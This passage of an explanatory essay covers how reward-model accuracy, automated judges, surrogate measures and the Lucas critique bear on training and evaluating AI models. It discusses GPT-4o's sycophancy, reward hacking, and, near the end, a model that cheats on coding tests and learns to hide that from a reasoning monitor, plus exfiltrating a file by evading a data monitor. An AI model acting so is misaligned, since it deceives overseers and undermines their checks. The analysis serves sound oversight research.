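Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and people like C best, then A, then B. The policy writes A and B equally often and C one time in a million.

| | Accurate reward model | Inaccurate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of C | 1 | 0 |
| Score of A | 0.01 | 1 |
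| Score of B | 0 | 0.01 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 100% | 33% |
| Reward variance | 0.000026 | 0.245 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. A training step changes the logit of answer y in proportion to

π(y) × (r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average score. For A, this is 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.005) = 0.0025 with the accurate reward model and 0.5 × (1 − 0.505) = 0.2475 with the inaccurate one. Both reward models make A more likely than B, as people would want, but the inaccurate one does it 99 times as fast.

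They differ on C. The accurate model raises C's logit, but only by about 0.000001 per step, because the policy rarely writes C. The inaccurate model lowers it by about half as much. In practice, a training algorithm estimates these changes from sampled answers, and a few hundred samples would almost certainly not include C.

If training ran to the optimum, the accurate reward model would produce a far better policy. With λ = 0.05, the optimal policy would write C more than 99% of the time under the accurate model and A almost always under the inaccurate one. But a developer with a limited budget would get a better policy from the inaccurate model, because training on it would at least replace B with A.

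Razin and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance, averaged over prompts, to the power of −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The actual slowdown can be greater than the minimum implies. In the example, the variance differs by a factor of about 9,400, which raises the minimum about 21-fold, but training takes 99 times as long. They also prove that, for policies with a separate logit for each answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow on a prompt where training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast.

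The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If the policy in the example wrote C half the time and B the other half, the accurate model's variance would be 0.25 and training would be fast. A benchmark therefore can't produce one ranking of reward models that holds for every policy, even if it ranks them by how fast they train a policy.

### What rescaling the scores changes

Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c², so a developer could give any reward model a high variance by changing its units. To make comparisons fair, Razin and colleagues first put all their reward models on the same overall scale. This would not help the accurate model in the example. Both models already use the same scores (0, 0.01 and 1), but nearly all of the accurate model's range separates an answer that the policy hardly ever writes from the others.

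A different kind of normalisation would remove the gap in speed. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, takes the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group with equal numbers of A and B, A would then score +1 and B −1 under both reward models, and the policy would learn to write A equally fast with either.

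Dividing by a tiny standard deviation also enlarges errors. If the gap of 0.01 between A and B were only noise in the reward model, GRPO would treat it like a clear difference in quality. Multiplying all scores by a constant can enlarge errors too, and it weakens the KL penalty, since multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing λ by ten. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that such rescaling did not change their results. They suggest training reward models to separate good and bad answers more widely, but how best to do this is an open question.

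### What happened in training runs

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human ratings would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of a strong existing reward model as the truth. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled with these scores, varying how many of the comparisons used the language model's own answers. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order.

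| Reward model | Accuracy on other models' answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True scores, squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful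 in general.

Choosing a reward model by its accuracy on a typical benchmark, which uses answers from other models, would have led to the wrong choice even without the artificial one. Of the three trained models in the table, the one with the highest accuracy on other models' answers had the lowest accuracy on the policy's. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises while the true reward falls.

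High variance does not guarantee larger gains in true reward either. In a second set of experiments with four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it increased the reward it assigned the most, but because it was inaccurate, true reward did not increase more than with the other models. The best reward model depended on the policy.

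Malik and colleagues found a similar dependence when they compared scores on their benchmark with training results. They trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models using PPO, a standard algorithm, and averaged the policy's results over nine tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The policy's average was 54.1 before this training. They also tested the reward models with "best-of-N" sampling, in which a model writes N answers (here 16) and outputs the one with the highest score. That test used a somewhat different set of tasks, so its results can be compared only with each other.

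| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's lineage, with similar training prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three weak ones from the same lineage | 6.1, 22.1, 41.4 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 | 20.8, 39.7, 49.8 |
| Two from the same lineage, with different training prompts | 65.8, 67.1 | 58.5, 57.0 | 49.2, 50.0 |
| Three from another lineage | 69.5, 72.1, 72.6 | 56.4, 55.8, 54.5 | 54.7, 55.7, 56.4 |

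Among the nine reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score did not visibly improve the results of PPO. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, while the reward model that scored 68.5 led to a slightly worse one. The three from another lineage had the highest benchmark scores but improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, so a developer who picked the top scorer would have gained very little from training.

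The other lineage's reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu and differs only in its later training. The gap persisted when Malik and colleagues reduced the KL penalty. It may have arisen because these reward models' scores varied little across Tulu's answers, or because the models were less accurate on those answers than on the benchmark's. The researchers also found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model a little higher than other reward models do, which might pull the policy towards a style it cannot easily produce.

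### What accuracy still buys

Accuracy matters most when a developer uses the reward model only to choose among existing answers, as in best-of-N sampling. This method leaves the policy unchanged and uses only the order of the scores, so a forecast is enough, as it was for the earlier decision to discard a harmful answer. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-N results. The three reward models that improved the policy so little in PPO were the best of the 17 at picking answers.

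Training on a reward model that is too inaccurate can make the policy worse. The reward model that scored 6.1 on the benchmark cut the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. Once a reward model is accurate enough to avoid this, the benefit of further accuracy depends on how long training lasts. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained on less accurate reward models could at first improve faster than those trained on more accurate ones, or even on the true scores, but their true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given level of true reward with less drift from the reference model. A developer who plans a long run therefore has more reason to seek accuracy than one who will stop after a few passes through the data.

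For training, the most useful measure of a reward model's accuracy is its accuracy on the policy's own answers. A developer can measure this by sampling answers from the policy and asking people to compare them, and can compute the reward variance from the same sample. Both figures go out of date as the policy changes, so the developer would have to measure them again during training. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers copy the method behind a benchmark's top reward model and train their own version from a model in the policy's lineage, rather than download the top model itself.

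## Automated evaluators as stand-ins for the outcome that matters

Developers also use predictors to choose between finished models, for example by releasing whichever version of a chatbot gets the higher average grade from a judge. They want to know whether people will be better off with the new version, but that may take months to find out and be hard to measure even then. The judge's grade is a surrogate, an easily obtained measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Medical researchers have relied on surrogates for decades, and have learned that a measurement can predict an outcome well and still lead them to choose the wrong treatment.

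### The surrogate paradox

A trial of a cancer drug can measure tumour size within months, while survival may take years. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when researchers may take such a shortcut. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, Prentice required that a test for an effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Let W be the treatment, S the surrogate, Y the true outcome and X whatever is known about a person beforehand. Prentice's main criterion is

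W ⊥ Y | S, X,

which means that for people with the same S and X, knowing which treatment they received says nothing more about Y.

In an invented example of what can happen when the criterion fails, a developer uses thumbs-up ratings as a surrogate for whether an answer solved the user's problem. The developer tries an old version and a more flattering new version on 1,000 users each.

| | Old version | New version |
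|---|---|---|
| Users who gave a thumbs-up | 500 | 700 |
| Problems solved among those users | 400 (80%) | 420 (60%) |
| Problems solved among the other users | 200 (40%) | 90 (30%) |
| Problems solved overall | 60% | 51% |

With either version, a thumbs-up is good evidence that the answer helped. The new version gets more thumbs-ups but solves fewer problems. Prentice's criterion fails because the chance of success after a thumbs-up is 80% with the old version and only 60% with the new one.

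*Criteria for surrogate end points* calls this the "surrogate paradox" and shows that it can occur even when raising the surrogate improves the outcome, because the treatment may also cause harm in another way. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, which are heart rhythm disturbances associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

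### Predicting long-term effects from short-term results

Economists face the same delay when they evaluate schools or job training. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measurements into one forecast of the long-term outcome. They use two sets of data. An experiment records the treatment and the surrogates but ends too early to record the outcome, while older records contain the surrogates and the outcome but not the treatment. The surrogate index is the average outcome in the older records among people with the same surrogates and background:

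μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The estimated treatment effect is the difference in the average index between the experiment's treated and untreated groups. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra mathematics point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with one 0.3 percentage points higher, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

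This estimate is correct under three assumptions. The treatment in the experiment must be unconfounded, the surrogates must meet Prentice's criterion (surrogacy), and the relation between surrogates and outcome must be the same in both datasets (comparability). Randomisation guarantees only the first. Athey, Chetty and colleagues prove that the three together have no testable implications in these data, so no check on the data could reveal that the estimate is wrong.

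In the thumbs-up example, the old version's records give an index of 0.8 for a thumbs-up and 0.4 otherwise. The forecast for the new version is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%, an improvement of 8 points, but the new version actually does 9 points worse than the old one.

Surrogacy can also fail because of confounding. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a hidden common cause of short-term engagement and long-term retention makes the index overestimate effects. For example, keen users may both click more this week and stay longer, so the index would overestimate how much retention improves when a change increases clicks without making users keener.

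The method has worked where researchers could check it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues tested it on a Californian job training programme with nine years of results, treating one site as the experiment and three others as the older records. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. The estimate is more precise because it leaves out later changes in employment that are unrelated to the programme.

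*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger check at Netflix. An A/B test gives a new version of a product to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who keep the old one. The researchers used a surrogate index to predict effects at day 63 from 14 days of data, for 1,098 test arms. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But the index missed at least a fifth of the changes that had a clear benefit at day 63. Most of the agreement must therefore come from changes with no clear benefit.

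Both checks used early measurements of nearly the same thing as the final outcome. A judge's grade measures something different from the user's benefit. It is more like the clicks that an advertiser uses as a surrogate for purchases in another example from Athey, Chetty and colleagues. When advertisements are informative, people who click often go on to buy, but a clickbait advertisement can raise clicks without interesting anyone in the product. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the shop's website, reduces the error. The researchers also propose a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies, which should help most when new interventions work in the same way as old ones.

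### Calibrating a judge and auditing each new model

Developers have an advantage over the economists because they can pay for some trustworthy grades for any new model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents a procedure that uses such grades. It calls their source the "oracle", which might be a panel of experts or a measure of what users later do.

The developer first has every candidate policy answer the same prompts, and a cheap judge scores all the answers. The developer then buys trusted labels Y for a small random sample of the current policy's answers and fits a function f(S, X) that converts the judge's score S into an expected label. The function is fitted by isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls as its input rises and keeps the average prediction equal to the average label. The recommended version also accounts for answer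 length, because judges often give long answers higher scores whatever their quality. A policy's estimated value is the average of f(S, X) over all its answers.

This is the surrogate index again, and it is right on average for a new policy π′ only if

E_π′[Y − f(S, X)] = 0.

The residual, Y − f(S, X), is the trusted label minus the prediction. To test whether its average is zero, the developer buys another 50 to 200 labels for the new policy's own answers. If the policy passes, the developer can keep using the old calibration. If it fails, they should recalibrate with labels from that policy or refuse to report a level (an absolute score such as 0.72) for it. In the thumbs-up example, the new version's mean residual is 0.51 − 0.68 = −0.17, which 100 labels would usually be enough to detect.

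The condition is weaker than Prentice's criterion because errors in opposite directions may cancel, so a judge can pass while consistently misrating a subgroup. For example, if the judge overrates answers to the tenth of users who are in distress by 0.27 and underrates all other answers by 0.03, the mean residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan recommend separate tests for subgroups where this matters.

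A pass may also mean only that the sample was too small. Suppose residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 labels, the standard error of their mean is 0.02, so the test would usually miss a shift of 0.02. Two versions of a model may well differ by no more than that. Detecting such a shift 80% of the time would take about 780 labels. The audit is therefore better at catching a badly misjudged policy than at choosing between two policies that perform similarly.

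### Results with five policies

Landesberg and Narayan tried the procedure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to anonymous models. The five policies were Llama 3.3 70B with a standard instruction, the same setup with a different random seed, the same model with an altered instruction, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per score, was the oracle. GPT-5 graded every answer, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the full set of trusted labels.

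The table gives averages over many sample sizes and shares of trusted labels. Scores run from 0 to 1. Only the last column of results includes the misleading policy.

| Method | Typical error | 95% intervals containing the true value | Pairs of policies ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0.083 | 0% | 90.9% |
| Calibrated scores | 0.023 | About 95% | 91.8% |
| Calibrated scores, allowing for length | 0.026 | About 95% | 94.4% |
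| Old answers, reweighted | 0.160 | 98% | 38.3% |
| Old answers, with stabilised weights | 0.025 | 99% | 47.1% |

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies, but intervals computed from the raw judge scores never contained it. They account for chance variation in which prompts were sampled, but not for the judge grading on a different scale from the oracle. Collecting more answers narrows the intervals without correcting this error.

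Calibration alone did not fix the intervals. When the researchers treated f as exact, their intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, because f itself came from a small sample. They got to about 95% by refitting f on many resampled versions of the data and using the estimate

average of f(S, X) over all answers + average of Y − f(S, X) over the labelled answers.

The second term corrects the average error of the first, using for each labelled answer a version of f fitted without it.

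Calibration helped less with ranking. Raw scores put 90.9% of pairs in the right order, and the best calibrated method added 3.5 points. With all the prompts and trusted labels for 5% of them, accuracy reached 99% for $4.05, compared with $55 for having the oracle grade everything, though the $4.05 excludes the audits. As with forecasts of misbehaviour before release, uncalibrated scores may therefore be enough to compare quite different models, but not to check a model against a fixed limit.

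The copy, the larger model and the model with the altered instruction passed the audit. The misleading policy failed. Its mean residual was −0.31, meaning that the calibrated scores overrated its answers by an average of 31 points out of 100, though they still correctly ranked it last. All five policies received the same prompts, so a developer who checked only for changes in users' questions would not have detected the problem.

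### Why old answers could not replace new ones

The last two rows of the table come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would do from answers that an old one wrote. A developer might want this when they have logs from the old model but cannot run the new one. The method gives each logged answer A to prompt X the weight

W = π′(A | X) / π₀(A | X),

where π₀ is the old policy. An answer that the new policy is twice as likely to write counts twice.

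These ratios multiply over every word. If the new policy is 5% more likely to choose each of an answer's 300 words, that answer's weight is more than two million. A few answers then dominate the average. The effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², measures how severe this problem is. If one answer in 1,000 has a weight of 500 and the others have 0.5 each, the effective sample size is about 4. For the three policies that actually differed from the base model, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample.

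Landesberg and Narayan smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95%. The method still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance, although they had expected smoothing to fix it. A high effective sample size means that the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate is close to the plain average of the old policy's answers, whichever new policy the developer is evaluating. This also explains the small typical error in the table. Most of the policies were about as good as the base model, so the base model's average was close to right for each of them but gave no way to rank them.

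What the logs lacked was coverage of the answers that the new policies would write. The researchers marked out a region containing 90% of each new policy's answers, and found that only 19% to 49% of the logged answers fell inside it. They prove that the standard error of such an estimate is at least

(σ/√n) × (α/√β) × √(1 + χ²),

where σ is the noise in the outcome, α and β are the shares of the new and old policies' answers in the region, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their answers within it. With these figures, α/√β is only 1.3 to 2.1, while the total inflation was 24 to 61 times. Most of it must have come from the mismatch inside the region, so the share of logs in the region may understate the problem.

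The computed probabilities were unreliable too. The identical copy should have had an effective sample size of 100% before smoothing, but had 26%. Even with exact probabilities, coverage in a simulation with a moderate difference between policies fell from over 80% for answers of 25 tokens (words or parts of words) to under 1% for answers of 400. Logs may still be good enough for short outputs, such as which tool a model chooses. For ordinary chatbot answers, generating new ones is cheap, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend doing that and spending the money on trusted labels.

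### When the oracle is also a model

Using GPT-5 as the oracle made a large experiment affordable, but it changes what the results mean. Let Y* be what the developer ultimately cares about. The error in a policy's estimated value is

E[Y* − f(S, X)] = E[Y* − Y] + E[Y − f(S, X)].

The audit tests the second term. Landesberg and Narayan assume the first term is zero and describe the choice of oracle as a governance question outside their statistical framework. If the judge and the oracle both overrate flattering answers by 0.2, the residuals average zero and the audit passes a flattering policy that should fail.

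The two models in the experiment could plausibly share errors of this kind, because both came from OpenAI and received the same grading instructions. Those instructions asked about relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness but did not mention truth. The 99% ranking accuracy measures how well a cheap model, with some calibration, reproduces the rankings of an expensive one. It is good evidence that the statistics work, but it provides little evidence about whether users would agree with the rankings.

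In a smaller experiment with a firmer standard, policies wrote programs for 257 coding problems, and unit tests, which run a program to check its results, determined whether each program worked. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and its own programs failed the audit, with a mean residual of −0.065. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to a model's preference for its own work.

Their figures suggest a simpler explanation, that the judge could hardly tell working code from broken code. The base policy passed 87.4% of the tests and GPT-4o mini 80.9%, a gap of exactly 6.5 points, so the calibrated judge had therefore given both policies the same average. For a policy told to write faulty code, which passed 56.0%, the calibrated estimate was still about 84%. A judge this weak would produce both results without any favouritism. The two policies that passed the audit had almost the same success rate as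 the base policy, so they would have passed even if the judge had given every program the same score. This weakness would have been much harder to see without labels that didn't come from a language model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Human feedback can also fail as a measure of the outcome that matters. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

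OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which grade a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users also seemed to like the new model, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

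The A/B test could show that the update caused people to rate the model more highly. To justify the release, OpenAI also needed higher ratings to mean that people were better served. Randomisation doesn't establish this, because the same rating could still mean different things in the two groups even when their users are comparable.

The ratings were especially open to doubt this time because the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards. OpenAI was therefore testing the model partly on the kind of feedback it had just trained the model to get. A thumbs-up may have been a fair sign of a useful answer in earlier versions, but once training rewarded it directly, the model could also get one by being agreeable. OpenAI also believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

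OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and no measurements of the update's effect on users' wellbeing, and it described its view of the causes as an early assessment. The account is still strong evidence for the narrower claim that a favourable randomised test led OpenAI to release a model it should have held back, because the company itself admitted this.

The expert testers gave OpenAI the nearest thing it had to a small sample of trusted labels. Their doubts were vague, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. Without a record of how often such doubts had proved right, OpenAI would have found it hard to decide how much weight to give them. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases when proxy measurements or expert judgement point to behaviour problems, even if A/B tests look good. An audit like Landesberg and Narayan's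 could have helped only if the people supplying the labels were looking for sycophancy, or at least did not enjoy it.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". But OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, about one every ten weeks, so a result like Netflix's at day 63 would arrive just before the next update. Long-term satisfaction is also still a surrogate, because a user who comes to depend on a chatbot's praise may stay satisfied for years.

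## The Lucas critique: patterns learned under one rule may not survive another

Once OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to earn thumbs-ups, a thumbs-up was probably weaker evidence that an answer was useful. Economists faced the same problem when governments began using statistical models to help set taxes and interest rates. The models described how people had behaved under the old rules, but governments wanted to know how people would behave if the rules changed.

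### From a gas pedal to a new tax

In 1938, the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum for the League of Nations reviewing Jan Tinbergen's statistical model of the business cycle (printed in Hendry and Morgan 1995, *Autonomy of Economic Relations*). Frisch thought the work was perhaps the most important advance in the field for years, but objected that Tinbergen assumed that equations fitted to data were the same kind of equation as those of economic theory. Frisch wanted "autonomous" relations, which stay the same when other parts of the economy change.

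Trygve Haavelmo explained the idea in 1944 with the example of a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can learn accurately how its top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. That is enough to drive at a chosen speed on that road, but the relation may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction are more autonomous, because they still describe one part of the mechanism when other parts change. Haavelmo also distinguished autonomy from persistence. A relation with little autonomy can hold for years if nothing disturbs it, so a long record of accuracy does not show that it would survive a change.

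Economists call an equation structural if it is invariant to a class of interventions, meaning that it keeps the same form and the same numbers whenever someone makes a change in that class. This is the original sense of the word, according to Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*. A reduced form instead gives an outcome as a function of outside causes alone. Suppose people want to buy 120 + m − 2p tonnes of some good at price p, where m stands for changes in their income. Producers supply 4(p − c) tonnes, where c is any extra cost per tonne. These two equations are structural, since each describes how one group behaves. Setting them equal and solving gives the reduced form for the quantity sold:

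Q = 80 + (2/3)m − (4/3)c.

Both descriptions fit the records perfectly as long as the price is free to move. If the government caps the price at 15 while m and c are zero, producers will supply only 60 tonnes. The supply equation gives this figure, but the reduced form still gives 80.

Jacob Marschak asked in 1953 how a government could predict the effect of a tax nobody had ever paid. Heckman (1999) explains in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* that the solution is to put the tax into the structural equations. With a tax of 6 per tonne, buyers pay p + 6 when producers receive p. Solving 120 − 2(p + 6) = 4p gives p = 18 and sales of 72 tonnes, down from 80.

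This works because a tax changes the price buyers pay, and the records contain other price changes. Heckman stresses that knowing the structure is useless without such a link between the new policy and past changes. If a government started setting taxes at random, and buyers had never faced that kind of uncertainty, nobody could learn from past data how they would respond.

Marschak also noticed that many decisions need only part of the structure. To predict sales under the tax, an official needs only the coefficient 4/3, which combines the slopes of supply and demand. If an earlier rise in costs of 3 per tonne cut sales by 4 tonnes, the official can predict that a tax of 6 will cut them by 8, without estimating either slope. In a 2010 paper, Heckman calls this approach Marschak's Maxim. It means answering a well-posed question with the fewest assumptions necessary and estimating only the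 combination of parameters that the answer depends on.

### Why the Phillips curve shifted

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the equations in the leading models of the economy were not structural, even though they forecast well. People decide what to buy, make and invest partly by what they expect the government to do. When the government changes its rule, sensible people change their expectations and therefore their behaviour, so the equations describing that behaviour change too. In Lucas's notation, the economy follows

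yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is chance, λ describes the government's rule and θ describes people's behaviour. Standard practice treated θ as a fixed set of numbers, when it was a function of λ. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique.

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's explanation, producers see the price of their own goods rise before they know what has happened to prices in general, so they raise output in case demand for their goods has really grown. But if they already expected all prices to rise, the increase gives them no reason to produce more.

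An invented country shows what follows. Its unemployment rate, in per cent, is

5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For decades the government has aimed for 2% inflation, missing slightly in either direction, and people have expected 2%. The records therefore fit the line "unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation" perfectly. The government calculates from this line that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%, so it aims for 6%. People's expectations take two years to catch up, and in year 4 the government gives up and returns to 2%.

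| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment forecast by the old line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

The forecast is exactly right in the first year, which would encourage the government to continue. By the third year the gain is gone, and getting rid of the inflation requires two extra points of unemployment. No amount of extra data from the years of 2% inflation would have revealed the danger, because expectations never changed in those years.

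Lucas rejects the defence that the old models' advice stays good for at least a few quarters because behaviour changes slowly, calling this hope "both false and misleading". If the government in the example announced its plan and people believed it, they would expect 6% inflation from the start and unemployment would stay at 5%. Even when people respond slowly, the decision should take the later harm into account.

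Forecasters in Lucas's day kept their models accurate by adjusting them to recent errors, much as developers retrain a predictor. In year 3 the old line predicts unemployment 2 points too low. A forecaster who raises its constant from 6 to 8 will be right the following year if inflation stays at 6%. But the adjusted line still implies that 8% inflation would cut unemployment to 4%, and a government that relied on it would repeat the mistake. Retraining can restore a predictor's accuracy without making it better at predicting the effects of the next change of rule.

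Models that ignore expectations can also understate a rule's effect. Lucas examined an earlier estimate of how much an investment tax credit would increase the equipment firms want to own. The estimate assumed that firms regard any credit as permanent. If a credit comes and goes, firms hurry to invest while it lasts. Lucas calculated that the effect would be about 4.5 times as large for a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one.

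### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Writers often cite two other warnings from the 1970s alongside the Lucas critique. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. He was writing about central banks, which had seen the money supply and spending move together and hoped to control spending by setting targets for the money supply. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, wrote that the more a society bases decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt both the indicator and the work it measures. For example, when schools are judged by test scores, teachers may drill pupils for the test at the expense of their education.

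All three can happen at one AI company. Suppose it finds that users who ask about certain chemicals are more likely to misuse its chatbot, and starts banning them. Users with bad intentions hear about the bans and look up the chemicals elsewhere. This is the Lucas critique, since people have adapted to a new rule. Managers then try to halve misuse by setting a target of halving the number of such questions. They reach the target by having the chatbot steer conversations away from chemistry, but misuse continues as before. As Goodhart warned, the number of questions has stopped tracking misuse because the company is controlling that number directly. Finally, the company judges its investigators by how many flagged accounts they clear each day, and they begin closing cases without reading them. This is Campbell's law, since the indicator has damaged the investigations themselves.

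These problems need different remedies. The company could estimate how users adapt, and it could address the failed target by measuring misuse more directly. Neither step would help with the investigators, who need a different incentive.

### Warning signs and the models that show them

Learned predictors are especially likely to rely on relations with little autonomy. Athey (2017), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, points out that they search a huge number of possible patterns and keep whatever predicts. If cats appear with pianos in more videos than dogs do, a classifier may use pianos to identify cats, and then fail when videos of dogs at pianos become fashionable. Nobody in that example is reacting to the classifier, so Athey's example of lenders who score people by their phone records is closer to the Lucas critique. Borrowers could respond to the scoring by visiting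 the parts of a city that raise their scores.

In AI oversight, the model itself may adapt to a new rule. Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 coding tasks and finds that its model cheated on 100 of them by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The model's written reasoning mentioned the tests in 80 of those 100 tasks and in 45 of the 900 it solved honestly. A monitor that flags any mention of the tests therefore catches 80% of the cheating, and only 2.3% of the unflagged tasks involve cheating. The developer now penalises flagged reasoning in training, and flags become rare. The table compares two things that may have happened.

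| In 1,000 tasks | Before | After, if the model mostly stopped cheating | After, if it mostly stopped mentioning the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 125 | 15 | 15 |
| Cheating among flagged tasks | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Cheating among unflagged tasks | 20 (2.3%) | 20 (2.0%) | 90 (9.1%) |
| All cheating | 100 | 30 | 100 |

The monitor's output and the results of checking every flag by hand are the same in the last two columns. A developer who assumed that 2.3% of unflagged tasks still involve cheating would be nearly right if the model had mostly stopped cheating, and too low by a factor of four if it had not. Experiments that train models against monitors could show which outcome is more likely, but the developer can find out what happened in this case by checking unflagged tasks. A random sample of 200 would contain about 4 tasks with cheating in the first case and about 18 in the second,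 provided that reviewers can recognise cheating without the sign.

For the old figures to carry over, the link between the sign S and the misconduct M has to be the same under the old rule g and the new rule g′:

P(M | S, g) = P(M | S, g′).

The mix of tasks must also remain similar, since a flag is less often right when cheating is rarer.

A fixed model that never learns the rule is the clearest case in which the critique does not apply. If the developer only stops flagged jobs, leaves the model's weights alone, and keeps information about the monitor out of its instructions and memory, the model cannot adapt. Its reasoning on a given task will mention the tests as often as before. The people using the model may still learn what triggers the monitor and word their requests differently. The next version may also learn about the monitor if its training data include descriptions of it or records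 of which jobs it stopped.

Selecting among finished models is a less obvious case. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models misbehave, and that 15 of those show a warning sign, as do 4 of the 80 good ones. If a developer discards every model with the sign, 5 of the remaining 81 misbehave. That is 6.2%, as the original data imply, because discarding some models does not change the others. But if the developer then builds new models from the survivors and they inherit the survivors' behaviour, about 6% will misbehave and almost none will show the sign, so the sign will no longer help to find the misbehaving models.

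The problem is worse in training than in Lucas's economy, because people have to notice a new rule before they respond to it, whereas a penalty in training changes a model even if the model has no information about the rule. Some signs should still survive. A model that copies a large file to an outside computer has to send a lot of data over some connection, however it words its reasoning. A monitor that measures outgoing data therefore depends on something closer to Haavelmo's laws of friction, although a model might still split the file into small pieces or find a connection that nobody measures.

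### How far the critique reaches

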